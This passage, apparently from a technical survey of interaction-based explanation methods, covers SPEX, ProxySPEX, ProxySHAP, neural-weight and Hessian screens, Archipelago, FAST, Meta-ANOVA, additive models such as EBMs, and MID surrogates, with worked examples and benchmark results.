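For one prompt of 128 sentences, the top-ranked triple was exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but agreement with people is indirect evidence that an explanation is correct, because a model may answer from memory or rely on other sentences. A correct explanation would then score badly.

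The altered trolley problem is a better test because the researchers changed the prompt to check the explanation. In their version, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track. A lever can switch the trolley's direction, but pulling it may cause physical strain. The model has to label the statement "You should not pull the lever" true or false. The statement is clearly true, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

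In this case, v(S) was the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

The single-word scores suggested replacing "trolley", but in a later article Butler and colleagues report that changing it to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. Replacing all four words in the interaction with synonyms reduced the failure rate to near zero. This result could reflect either a true four-word interaction or a strong effect of the pair "pulling" and "lever", so replacing only those two words would be a useful further check.

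Llama 3.2 3B did almost as badly on the same prompt but for different reasons, answering correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the last sentence, which says that you have not yet stretched, and found a sizeable interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". That sentence should only make the correct answer more obvious, but when Kang and colleagues deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The explanation was right about the direction of the change but accounted for only a small part of the errors.

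SPEX can also indicate redundancy. A vision-language model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. Patches showing the dog interacted positively with patches showing the ball, while patches showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, presumably because any one part is enough to recognise the dog.

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 were released in 2024, and DistilBERT in 2019. The later studies in this section mostly use models of the same age, so it is unclear how sparse the interactions are in the much more capable models of late 2026.

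### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

Running a large model more than 30,000 times for one prompt takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it also assumes hierarchy, meaning that if a group has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

To measure this, Butler and colleagues take the groups with the k largest coefficients. For each group, they compute the fraction of its subsets with exactly one feature fewer that are also on the list, then average these fractions. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three groups score 1 (the empty group by convention), and {1, 3} scores 1/2 because {1} is on the list but {3} is not, so the average is 7/8. On 20 inputs from each of two tasks, the average was above 80% for every k they plotted.

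Nearly 100% of groups could be built up one feature at a time with every intermediate group also on the list. A stricter measure, which requires all of a group's subsets to be on the list, declined as k grew.

These figures come from sentiment classification with DistilBERT and image captions with CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image, so they may not apply to models that generate text. Some of the hierarchy also comes from the Fourier formula itself. In the example that needs all three features, only the triple has a non-zero Möbius coefficient, but all the Fourier coefficients are equally large. A high rate therefore does not mean that the pairs inside an important triple have any effect of their own.

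Boosted trees suit this structure. A tree splits on one feature and then on another below it, so it finds a pair most easily when one of the two already helps on its own. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the outputs from the masks, and choose their settings by cross-validation.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.
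4. Refit the kept coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validated error.

Step 3 works upwards from the leaves. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients for a group of features becomes that group's new coefficient, and half their difference becomes the coefficient for the group plus the splitting feature. In the house price example, the branch with size removed has leaves of 150 and 180, which give a constant of 165 and a location coefficient of −15. The branch with size known gives 225 and −25. Combining the branches gives a constant of 195 and coefficients of −30 for size, −20 for location and (−15 + 25)/2 = 5 for the pair, as before.

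Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks, where n is the number of features. For 100 features, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks. On film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth as many model runs. Total time fell by a smaller factor, about 3 for reviews and 5 for captions, because fitting the trees takes time. The number of masks also grows faster than SPEX's as inputs get longer. For 1,000 features, the largest multiplier gives about 80,000 masks, more than SPEX uses at that length, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to very long prompts.

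Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reached an average R² about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso, an additive regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The researchers also used the fitted coefficients to find the set of features whose removal should change the output most. Removing ProxySPEX's set from the real input changed the output over 20% more than removing the lasso's.

The method depends on the trees fitting well. In simulations, the boosted trees did poorly on functions with a few large groups and no matching smaller ones, a failure discussed in a later section.

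### Interactions among training images and attention heads

The same search works for anything an analyst can remove. Butler and colleagues treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, as features. In their setup, v(S) is the score that a network trained only on the images in S gives the correct class of one test image, minus its highest score for a wrong class. Each value requires training a new network, so they reused 300,000 results from an earlier study in which each network was trained on half of the images.

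The study examined 60 test images. The training set contains about 1.25 billion pairs of images. In some of the selected groups of training images, the images made overlapping contributions, such as a cluster of dogs with silhouettes similar to the horse in the test image. In others, images from different classes together helped to mark a boundary. The study illustrates its findings with examples and did not retrain networks without the selected groups, so the groups are best treated as candidates for such a test.

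In the second study, the features were attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 231 multiple-choice questions about American history. They took three neighbouring layers at a time, with 96 heads in total, and switched off random sets of heads. The value function was accuracy on 120 of the questions. Each group of layers needed 5,000 runs, which took about two and a half hours.

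ProxySPEX then chose which heads to keep. The reduced models were more accurate on the remaining 111 questions than those chosen by the lasso or by taking the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, mostly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variance in later layers. Butler and colleagues later reported that pruning could even improve on the full model. With 111 questions, though, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so small improvements could be due to chance.

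An outside comparison found less need to model interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal most reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems. A method that ignores interactions searched all 1,024 heads with 300 runs and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which used 500 runs on 96 heads. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget, so this result may not hold at its full budget. Still, the comparison suggests that the effects of single heads can be enough to find a few critical ones. Choosing a large set to remove together is harder, because the heads in it may substitute for one another.

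### ProxySHAP: correcting the trees

The coefficients from ProxySPEX describe the fitted trees, and more model runs do not guarantee that they converge to those of the black box. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, propose ProxySHAP to fix this. It also fits boosted trees to masked outputs, and uses the fact that the Shapley and Banzhaf indices are linear:

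score of v = score of the trees + score of (v − the trees).

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly. An input reaches a given leaf only if certain features are known and certain others are removed. Suppose a leaf adds 10 when word 1 is known and word 2 is removed. It contributes 10 for word 1 and −10 for the pair, because the leaf adds nothing when both words are known. Adding up these contributions over all leaves gives the trees' scores, as in TreeSHAP-IQ.

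Calculating each score directly takes time proportional to the number of nodes, whereas the number of Fourier coefficients can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth. In the tests, the direct calculation was usually between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as using Fourier coefficients. It also avoids dropping small coefficients, a step that made ProxySPEX somewhat less accurate.

The second part is the residual correction. For each sampled mask, ProxySHAP subtracts the trees' prediction from the real output. It then estimates the score of these differences by reweighting them as SHAP-IQ does. If the sample includes every mask, the total is exact even if the trees fit badly.

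With a limited sample, however, the correction can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues prove that if all subset sizes are equally likely, the variance of such an estimate for groups of k features, with k at least 2, is at most a constant times

M² · n^(k−1) / (number of masks),

where M is the largest absolute value of the function being scored. They also show that the growth with n is unavoidable in the worst case. For single features, n^(k−1) becomes log n. With 100 features and 10,000 masks, n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for triples. At order three, the typical error could then be as large as the biggest residual.

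A few rare masks with very large weights cause this. For 100 features, the mask that removes only one particular pair has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being drawn, but when it is drawn, its output has a weight of about 5,000 in that pair's score before averaging. The proof assumes that the masks used for the correction are independent of those used to fit the trees. ProxySHAP uses the same masks for both because this gave lower errors in practice, so the bound is only a guide.

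Thies and colleagues advise using the correction mainly below 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1). On 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved Shapley pair scores for up to 90 features if the budget was large. It made the scores for triples worse above 30 features, even with large budgets.

### Results on 54 datasets

The full comparison covered tables, images, text, molecules, image–caption pairs and synthetic functions, usually explaining the model's output on 30 inputs per dataset. ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ had lower errors for pairwise interactions on some datasets with about 30 features when it could use many model evaluations. Replacing ProxySHAP's trees with a linear formula that includes interaction terms sometimes worked better, but the formula has too many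 terms to be practical for long inputs or high-order interactions.

The tree settings mattered most for very long inputs. On two datasets with 1,617 and 1,776 features, 2,000 trees of depth three gave clearly better scores than the default of 100 trees of depth six.

These two results come from a favourable setting. For every table with more than 25 features, the black box was a boosted-tree model, which another set of boosted trees can imitate easily. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks and synthetic functions. In those tests, true scores were available only for inputs with at most 90 features, and the text inputs were short. ProxySPEX was also run with the same default tree settings as ProxySHAP, although it normally tunes its own, so the size of the gap between the two methods is less certain than which one is better.

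The test closest to a long prompt used CLIP on 200 image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features each. True scores aren't available at this size, so the researchers inserted and deleted features in order of their estimated importance and measured how the output changed. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than both ProxySPEX and the regression designed for this task. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and did not help.

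### Which method to use

For pair scores with 16 to 60 features, ProxySHAP is now a better starting point than the sampling and regression methods of the previous section. KernelSHAP-IQ is the alternative when model runs take little compute. Below 30 features, the analyst should include the correction. For longer inputs or triples, it is usually better to omit the correction and use the time for more masks or better-tuned trees.

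ProxySPEX is the natural choice for finding a short formula that predicts a model's outputs on masked inputs, for example to decide which sentences or heads to remove together. SPEX needs many more model runs on inputs with a few hundred features, but it can find a large group of features that has an effect even when its subsets have none. The boosted trees in ProxySPEX may miss such a group. According to Butler and colleagues, code for both methods is available in the shapiq project.

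All three produce more output than anyone can comfortably read, which both the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers list as a limitation. The 200 coefficients for one prompt explain little until the analyst converts them to a familiar index and picks out the largest. Grouping words into phrases or sentences before the search makes the result easier to read and reduces the number of model runs, but it hides interactions between words in the same group.

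## Detecting interactions from weights, gradients and quick screens

ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP use only a model's outputs on masked inputs. An analyst who can read the model's weights or compute its gradients can sometimes find candidate groups with less work, and then measure only those. Other shortcuts need only queries but give only a rough ranking. In either case, a false candidate wastes some model runs before measurement rules it out, but the analyst never measures a group left off the shortlist, so the shortlist should be longer than the list of interactions they expect to report.

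### Reading the weights

Each hidden unit of a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. If no unit depends on every feature in a group, each term of that sum leaves out at least one of the features, so the group does not interact. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) bases Neural Interaction Detection (NID) on this fact.

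In a trained network most weights are non-zero, so nearly all features meet at nearly every unit. NID therefore scores how strongly they meet in the first hidden layer:

score(S) = Σ z_u · min |w_uj|, summed over the units u, with the minimum over the features j in S.

Here w_uj is the weight from feature j to unit u. The unit's influence z_u is the sum, over all paths from the unit to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. It is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's value. The formula uses the smallest weight because a unit whose weight on one feature is near zero can barely combine that feature with the others.

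Suppose one unit has weights of 3, 2 and 0.1 on features x₁, x₂ and x₃ and an influence of 2, and another has weights of 0, 1 and 4 and an influence of 0.5. Then the pair x₁ and x₂ scores 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, the pair x₂ and x₃ scores 0.7, and the pair x₁ and x₃ scores 0.2.

For larger groups, NID uses a greedy ranking that doesn't require running the model. At each unit it considers only the two features with the largest weights, then the three with the largest weights, and so on, and it adds up each group's scores across units. With 30 features and 140 first-layer units, this gives at most 4,060 candidates out of about a billion possible groups.

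Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten known functions of ten features. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. NID averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves and 0.76 for the H-statistic. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 950 interacting pairs, NID's AUC was 0.98.

The result depends on how the analyst trains the network. Tsang and colleagues penalised large weights and, in one version, added a small separate network for each feature to absorb the main effects. The small networks helped on some functions. On another, they approximated √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) with a separate curve for each feature, and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.70.

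PID, a successor to NID, ranks interactions using the topology of the network's connections. *Meta-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists average AUCs of 0.957 for PID and 0.951 for NID on the same ten functions. That gap is smaller than the gap between the two published averages for NID.

Weight-based scores can also be high for inputs that don't interact. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, but the pair scores 2. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) alone does have an interaction but scores only 1. Tsang and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, though partial cancellation would also inflate scores. NID also often reports a three-way interaction for x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which has only pairwise ones.

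NID detects interactions only at the first hidden layer, a choice that has some support. Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, found that a network trained on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ tended to keep the two products apart in the first layer and mix them in the second. But Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that the method works only for plain feed-forward networks. It cannot handle convolutions or the self-attention layers of language models.

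### Second derivatives along a path

Janizek and colleagues propose Integrated Hessians, which works for any network with usable second derivatives. It extends Integrated Gradients, a method for single features that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to x and adds up each feature's slope on the way:

φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Since φ_i is itself a function of all the features, the same formula can split it again. For two different features, this gives

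Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ.

The main effect Γ_ii has the same form with j = i, plus (x_i − x′_i) times the double integral of the slope ∂f/∂x_i. All the entries add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, the mixed derivative is 1 and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁ = 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. For Γ₁₁, the second derivative is zero and the slope in x₁ is 3αβ, so Γ₁₁ = 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. The same calculation for x₂ gives Γ₂₂ = 1.5. The output of 6 therefore splits into four entries of 1.5.

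Half of the output goes to main effects, although neither feature alone moves the output from zero. The pair's Möbius coefficient is 6. The off-diagonal entries are useful for ranking pairs, but they do not measure the share of the output that disappears without the interaction. They also depend on the baseline and the path, and Sarpong and Commey ask analysts to report both.

ReLU networks need smoothing first because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) rises from 0 at the baseline (−1, −1) to 2 at (1, 1), so the four entries should add up to 2. Without smoothing, both off-diagonal entries are zero and the total is only 0.61. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/b)·log(1 + e^(bz)), without retraining. As b grows, SoftPlus approaches ReLU and the total approaches 2, with main effects of about 0.65 each and off-diagonal entries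 of about 0.35 each. Comparing the total with the change in output is therefore a quick check on the calculation. With a smaller b, the calculation needs fewer points along the path but explains a smoother function than the real model.

Integrating along the path also matters for smooth networks. Suppose a network gives a high output when exactly one of two yes/no features is present. Its surface can be flat at all four possible inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the curved region between the inputs, so integrating along it can still detect the interaction.

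Janizek and colleagues say that about 50 points on the path are enough for most problems and fewer than 300 for any. In their simulations with ten features, Integrated Hessians identified the strongest interactions faster than NID. The paper is inconsistent on whether the method also beat a sampled Shapley interaction index, which took far longer to compute.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives only to shortlist interacting pixels. It starts from one important pixel, collects the pixels that interact most with it, and scores the resulting set by other means. Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions and used a different smooth curve. Their test replaces the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast accuracy falls. H-Sets scored higher than Archipelago, described below, on all four ImageNet networks (0.26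 to 0.38, against 0.21 to 0.32).

It is unclear how much the second derivatives contributed. Mehrotra and colleagues raised the threshold for an interaction from 0.1 to 0.8 on one network, and the score barely changed. When H-Sets started from random pixels instead of important ones, it did worse than Archipelago on two of the four networks. The rule as written also accepts only positive second derivatives, so it would miss pairs that weaken each other.

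### Testing each pair in two contexts

Archipelago, from *How does this interaction affect me?*, needs only model queries. For every pair of features in one input, it computes the four-cell contrast with all other features known (the full effect) and again with all of them removed (the pure effect), then averages the two squares. For location and garden in the three-feature house example, the effects are 15 and 0, so the score is (225 + 0)/2 = 112.5. The pair's Möbius coefficient is zero, but Archipelago still detects the interaction because it includes the contrast with all other features known.

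Most runs are reused for several pairs, so testing p features takes p² + p + 2 runs in total, or 10,102 for 100 features. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets. If x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, it reports all three as one set, whether or not they have a three-way interaction.

Two contexts can still miss a strong interaction. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least three of five warning signs are present, and the input has all five. For any pair, the contrast is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 with the other three signs removed and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 with them kept, so Archipelago detects no interactions. But the contrast is 1 when one other sign is kept and −1 when two are, so each pair interacts in six of the eight possible contexts. The Shapley interaction index is also zero here, as it was for the majority vote among three features. Averaging the squared contrasts over a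 few random contexts would reveal the interaction.

*How does this interaction affect me?* assumes that interactions are unlikely to require a mix of known and removed features, since a blank token has no meaning. In tests on a text classifier and an image classifier, adding random contexts to the first two made little difference to the top pairs. The assumption is less convincing for tabular data, where a baseline is often a realistic value.

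On four simulated functions of 40 features, Archipelago ranked the pairs perfectly, while NID and the Shapley interaction index did little better than chance on three of the four. But the functions favoured Archipelago, because some of their terms respond only when 20 features all take particular values, which happens about once in a million random inputs.

Archipelago also gives each set an attribution, v(S) − v(∅). These attributions correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of phrases in film reviews, compared with 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. But the attribution, like the ratings, measures a phrase's total effect, including main effects, rather than interaction strength.

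For long inputs, newer search methods need fewer runs. A 300-word review takes Archipelago 90,302 runs, while ProxySPEX would use roughly 5,000 to 20,000.

### Cutting each feature once

FAST, which Yin Lou, Rich Caruana, Johannes Gehrke and Giles Hooker published in 2013, ranks the pairs in a whole dataset. It was designed for training data, but an auditor can use the black box's outputs in place of the original targets:

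1. Fit an additive model to the outputs and compute the residuals, the part it leaves unexplained.
2. For each pair, cut each feature's range once, which divides the rows into four boxes.
3. Fit a constant to the residuals in each box and record how much this reduces the squared error.
4. Try other cuts, keep the largest reduction, and rank the pairs by it.

Running totals over a grid make each cut quick to evaluate. The black box runs only on real rows, and only once per row, however many pairs there are. In the example with four equally common kinds of house, the additive model leaves residuals of 5 and −5. Four constants reproduce these residuals exactly, so the gain is 25 per row, which is the variance of the interaction.

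Four constants fit some interaction shapes better than others. If f = x₁x₂ and both features are evenly spread between −1 and 1, the best cuts are at zero and capture 56% of the interaction's variance. If the interaction alternates between 1 and −1 on a four-by-four checkerboard, the best cuts capture only 11%. FAST therefore underrates interactions that change direction repeatedly. It can also overrate a pair if the additive model fits badly, because the four constants then also fit leftover main effects.

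FAST remains in use for choosing the pairs in explainable boosting machines. The next section covers models of this kind.

### Screening larger groups in a trained model

FAST stops at pairs. Meta-ANOVA, from Choi and colleagues, uses a score that can rule out many larger groups at once:

I(S) = E[Var(D_S f | x_S)].

Here D_S f is the mixed partial derivative of f with respect to the features in S. The variance is over random draws of the other features with x_S fixed, and the average is over x_S. Choi and colleagues prove that I(S) is zero exactly when every component that contains S and at least one more feature is zero.

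For f = x₁x₂ + x₃, the slope in x₃ is always 1, so I(x₃) = 0 and no group containing x₃ can interact. The slope in x₁ is x₂, which varies, so x₁ remains a candidate. The mixed derivative in x₁ and x₂ is constant, which rules out every larger group containing both.

The screen first removes features with a negligible total effect. It then computes I for each remaining feature and considers a pair only if I exceeds a threshold for both features. It considers a triple only if I exceeds a threshold for all three of its pairs, and so on up to a chosen order. Finally, it fits small neural networks, one for each surviving group, to the black box's outputs.

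This search also finds the product of three ±1 features that a search by pairwise H-statistics misses, because I is positive for each feature and each pair. (For yes/no features, differences replace the derivatives.)

The screen takes a long time on a slow model. Choi and colleagues estimate derivatives by moving features slightly up and down, for every combination of one row's x_S with another row's remaining values. With 500 rows, this takes 500,000 model runs per feature and a million per pair. The screen saves computation by reducing the number of groups that have to be tested or fitted afterward.

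The guarantee concerns the process that generated the data. If the true function is smooth and the black box converges to it everywhere as the training set grows, the estimated scores converge to the true ones, though more slowly at each higher order. An auditor can apply the theorem directly to a smooth black box, but tree ensembles have step-like outputs, so their scores depend on how far the inputs are moved.

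On NID's ten test functions, Meta-ANOVA had an average AUC of 0.92 for detecting interacting pairs, below NID and PID but above Additive Groves. The comparison did not include larger groups, so it provides little evidence about how well Meta-ANOVA serves its main purpose.

The results on real data are mixed. In one run on a German credit dataset with 61 features, screening kept 58 of the 1,891 possible components of order one or two. Screening and fitting those 58 took 204 seconds, compared with 2,361 seconds for fitting all 1,891. The 58-component model had an AUC of 0.778, close to the original neural network's 0.787.

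For Californian house prices, the black box had a mean squared error of 0.164. Meta-ANOVA's error was 0.224 with pairs, 0.200 with triples and 0.165 with groups of four, which suggests that larger groups matter. But on the same data, TreeHFD with pairs left only 1% of a boosted-tree model's variance unexplained, so part of Meta-ANOVA's improvement may come from the larger model's extra flexibility. Meta-ANOVA's screen kept all 28 pairs and all 56 triples at its default threshold.

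On an online news dataset, the screen reached its 300-pair limit for most of the thresholds tried. The theorem does not cover groups that such a limit excludes.

### Choosing a screen

| Screen | Access needed | Cost | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NID | weights of a feed-forward network | no model runs | any order, whole dataset |
| Integrated Hessians | second derivatives, after smoothing if the network uses ReLU | up to about 300 points per input | pairs, one prediction |
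| Archipelago | queries | p² + p + 2 runs per input | pairs, merged into sets, one prediction |
| FAST | queries or stored outputs | one run per row | pairs, whole dataset |
| Meta-ANOVA | queries | 2n² runs per feature and 4n² per pair, for n rows | up to a chosen order, whole dataset |

For tabular data, FAST is the natural first step because it needs no new model runs once the outputs are stored. The analyst can then measure the highest-ranked pairs with the unnormalised H-statistic or the superset measure. If an additive model with those pairs still reproduces the black box poorly, Meta-ANOVA's score on a small sample of rows can help identify which features are involved in interactions among three or more.

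## Replacing a black box with a low-order model

With a shortlist of interactions, an analyst can build a model that contains only main effects and a few small groups of interacting features. The analyst can train this model on the original data and use it instead of the black box, or fit it to the black box's outputs as a surrogate.

A model trained on the data describes patterns in the data. If it predicts new cases as well as the black box, the black box may be unnecessary, but the two can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A surrogate, which is trained on the black box's predictions, describes the black box, including its mistakes. This description applies only to inputs like those used for the fit, and it is only as close as the surrogate's error allows.

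Lengerich and colleagues used the COMPAS data to train some additive models to predict which defendants reoffended and others to predict the COMPAS score. If age mattered much more in the models that predict the score than in those that predict reoffending, for example, the score would probably give age too much weight.

The curves of an additive model trained on data also depend on the training algorithm. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared six algorithms and found that even two based on boosted trees could produce quite different curves from the same data. An algorithm that always updates the curve of the most useful feature next tends to rely on a few features, while one that updates each feature's curve in turn relies on more of them.

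### Additive models with selected pairs

A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one function per feature. A GA²M also includes functions of selected pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up, such as log-odds for a yes/no outcome. A reader can plot each f_i as a curve and each f_ij as a heat map, then look up one value on each plot and add the values to get the prediction on that scale.

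The best-known GA²M is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a software package of the same name. The basic fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a very small tree that splits on only one feature, and add a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve. Move to the next feature and fit what is still unexplained. Cycle through all the features for many rounds.
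2. Keep these curves fixed, rank the pairs on the residuals with FAST, and select the highest-ranked ones.
3. Fit the selected pairs in the same way, using trees that split only on the two features of a pair.
4. Repeat the procedure on random subsets of the rows and average the results.

Because each step is so small, the order of the features makes little difference, and the model splits credit among correlated features. Newer versions no longer cycle strictly through the features. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, the default since February 2024 has also included greedy steps and smoothing, which can improve accuracy but may change the curves. Analysts should therefore record the software version with any curve they report.

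The user sets the number of pairs directly or as a multiple of the number of features. CRAN's *Package {ebm}* lists a default multiple of 0.9, which gives 18 pairs for 20 features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports a default of five times the number of features. For a table with 8 or 11 columns, that is enough to include every pair, so the number of pairs in a fitted EBM is little guide to how many interactions the data contain. It is better to add pairs only while held-out error keeps falling by more than it varies between folds. The R package also accepts larger groups of features that the user names, so an analyst can include a triple found by one of the screens in the previous section.

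### Neural additive models

A neural additive model (NAM) replaces each curve with a small neural network that receives only one feature, and trains all the networks together. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, use networks with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. They extend the NAM to groups of any size,

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T), summed over the chosen groups T,

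with one network per group. Their full second-order version includes every pair, which means 231 pair networks for a credit dataset with 22 features.

Other neural models, such as *GAMI-Net* (2020), include only selected pairwise interactions. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) learns the selection during training, and its single-feature version can select 500 of a dataset's 5,000 features.

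Koike's BAM also restricts the shape of each surface. It adds up a small number of terms, usually 15, each a single smooth peak or valley over two features. In a three-term model of survival on the *Titanic*, for example, one peak covers women in first class and one valley covers adults in third class. Koike argues that the surfaces of ordinary GA²Ms are often too irregular to compare with what experts know.

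### Accuracy compared with unrestricted models

Koike compared these models on six datasets. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) for the three with numerical targets. XGBoost, the unrestricted model, ran with its default settings.

| Dataset | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | BAM, 15 terms | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 | 0.469 |
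| Bike sharing | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.721 | 0.633 |

Adding pairs closed the whole gap to XGBoost for house prices, 85% of it for bike rentals and about half of it for wine. In the three classification tasks, pairs raised the EBM's AUC by only 0.001 to 0.008. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* also found smaller benefits in classification. XGBoost clearly beat the paper's additive model on four of ten classification datasets, and an EBM with pairs beat that model on three.

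EBMs did less well on *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with 51 datasets and carefully tuned competitors. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on which method wins on each dataset, with 1,000 set to a random forest with default settings (*Lost in Aggregation*, 2026). After tuning and ensembling, the EBM reached 1,292 and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, reached 1,532. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means LightGBM does better about 80% of the time. The differences in error were more modest. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

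Boosted trees are no longer the strongest unrestricted models. In a leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), Kumo-Tabular, a neural network pretrained on many tables (a tabular foundation model), won 95% of its comparisons without tuning. In another leaderboard from the same report, tuned and ensembled LightGBM won 52%. A low-order model that matches boosted trees may therefore still perform well below the best available model.

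*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a GA²M that uses smooth curves called splines and includes every pair of features. On 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods for regression and 7th of 32 for classification. In early experiments, adding triples brought no significant improvement and took too much computation to pursue. These results support the accuracy of second-order models more than their readability, since a model with every pair of 20 features has 190 surfaces to read.

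Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed a connected region from the middle of each dataset, trained on the remaining rows and tested inside the region. On 22 datasets, the GA²M's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average. Two datasets contributed more than 60% of that advantage. The median difference was 0.12, and LightGBM's R² fell less on four datasets. Smooth low-order terms may help a model predict within gaps in its training data, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

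### Maximum Interpretation Decomposition

None of these comparisons shows how a particular black box works. For that, the analyst needs a surrogate fitted to its outputs. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, present an R package for this purpose. Its method, Maximum Interpretation Decomposition (MID), takes a black box f and a maximum order m. It chooses all the components up to that order together to minimise the uninterpreted variation ratio,

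U = E[(f(X) − F_m(X))²] / Var f(X),

where F_m is the sum of the components. Each component must also satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. U equals 1 − R², so it is the share of the black box's variance that the analyst gives up for a simpler description. For the four equally common kinds of house, U is 25/1,325, or 1.9%, at order one and zero at order two.

Like the procedure of Ferrere and colleagues, midr needs only one model output per row of data. It represents each curve by its values at a set of points and each surface by its values on a grid, and finds all these values by least squares. In one timing test with 10,000 rows, 16 features and 3,400 values to find, the fit took between 18 and 55 seconds with five of the six available solvers. If several solutions fit equally well, the default solver returns the one with the smallest total squared effects.

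The worked example uses Friedman's simulation with ten features, in which only x₁ and x₂ interact. Asashiba and colleagues trained a small neural network on 2,000 rows and fitted a surrogate with ten main effects and all 45 pairs. U was 0.0012 on the training rows and 0.0053 on 2,000 new rows, so the surrogate had overfitted slightly. Asashiba and colleagues recommend checking U on new data for this reason. U was still very low on the new rows, and the plotted surface for x₁ and x₂ closely matched the true function.

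A surrogate with a low U can still make noticeable errors in single predictions, because U is a ratio of squared quantities. The surrogate's typical error is √U times the standard deviation of the black box's outputs, or 7% of that standard deviation when U is 0.0053 and 22% when U is 0.05. It helps to report U at both order one and order two, because the difference is the benefit of including pairs. The U that remains at order two comes from larger groups of features and estimation error.

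Asashiba and colleagues also tested MID with two strongly correlated features and the target x₁ + x₂² plus noise. They trained 50 neural networks, each on 200 rows. The networks matched the true function where there were data but often not elsewhere. Partial dependence curves varied with the networks' behaviour outside the data, whereas MID and accumulated local effects recovered the true curves every time. Asashiba and colleagues call this property pragmatic stability, meaning two models get the same decomposition if they agree on all inputs that can occur. Like the generalised functional ANOVA, MID therefore misses unusual behaviour outside the data.

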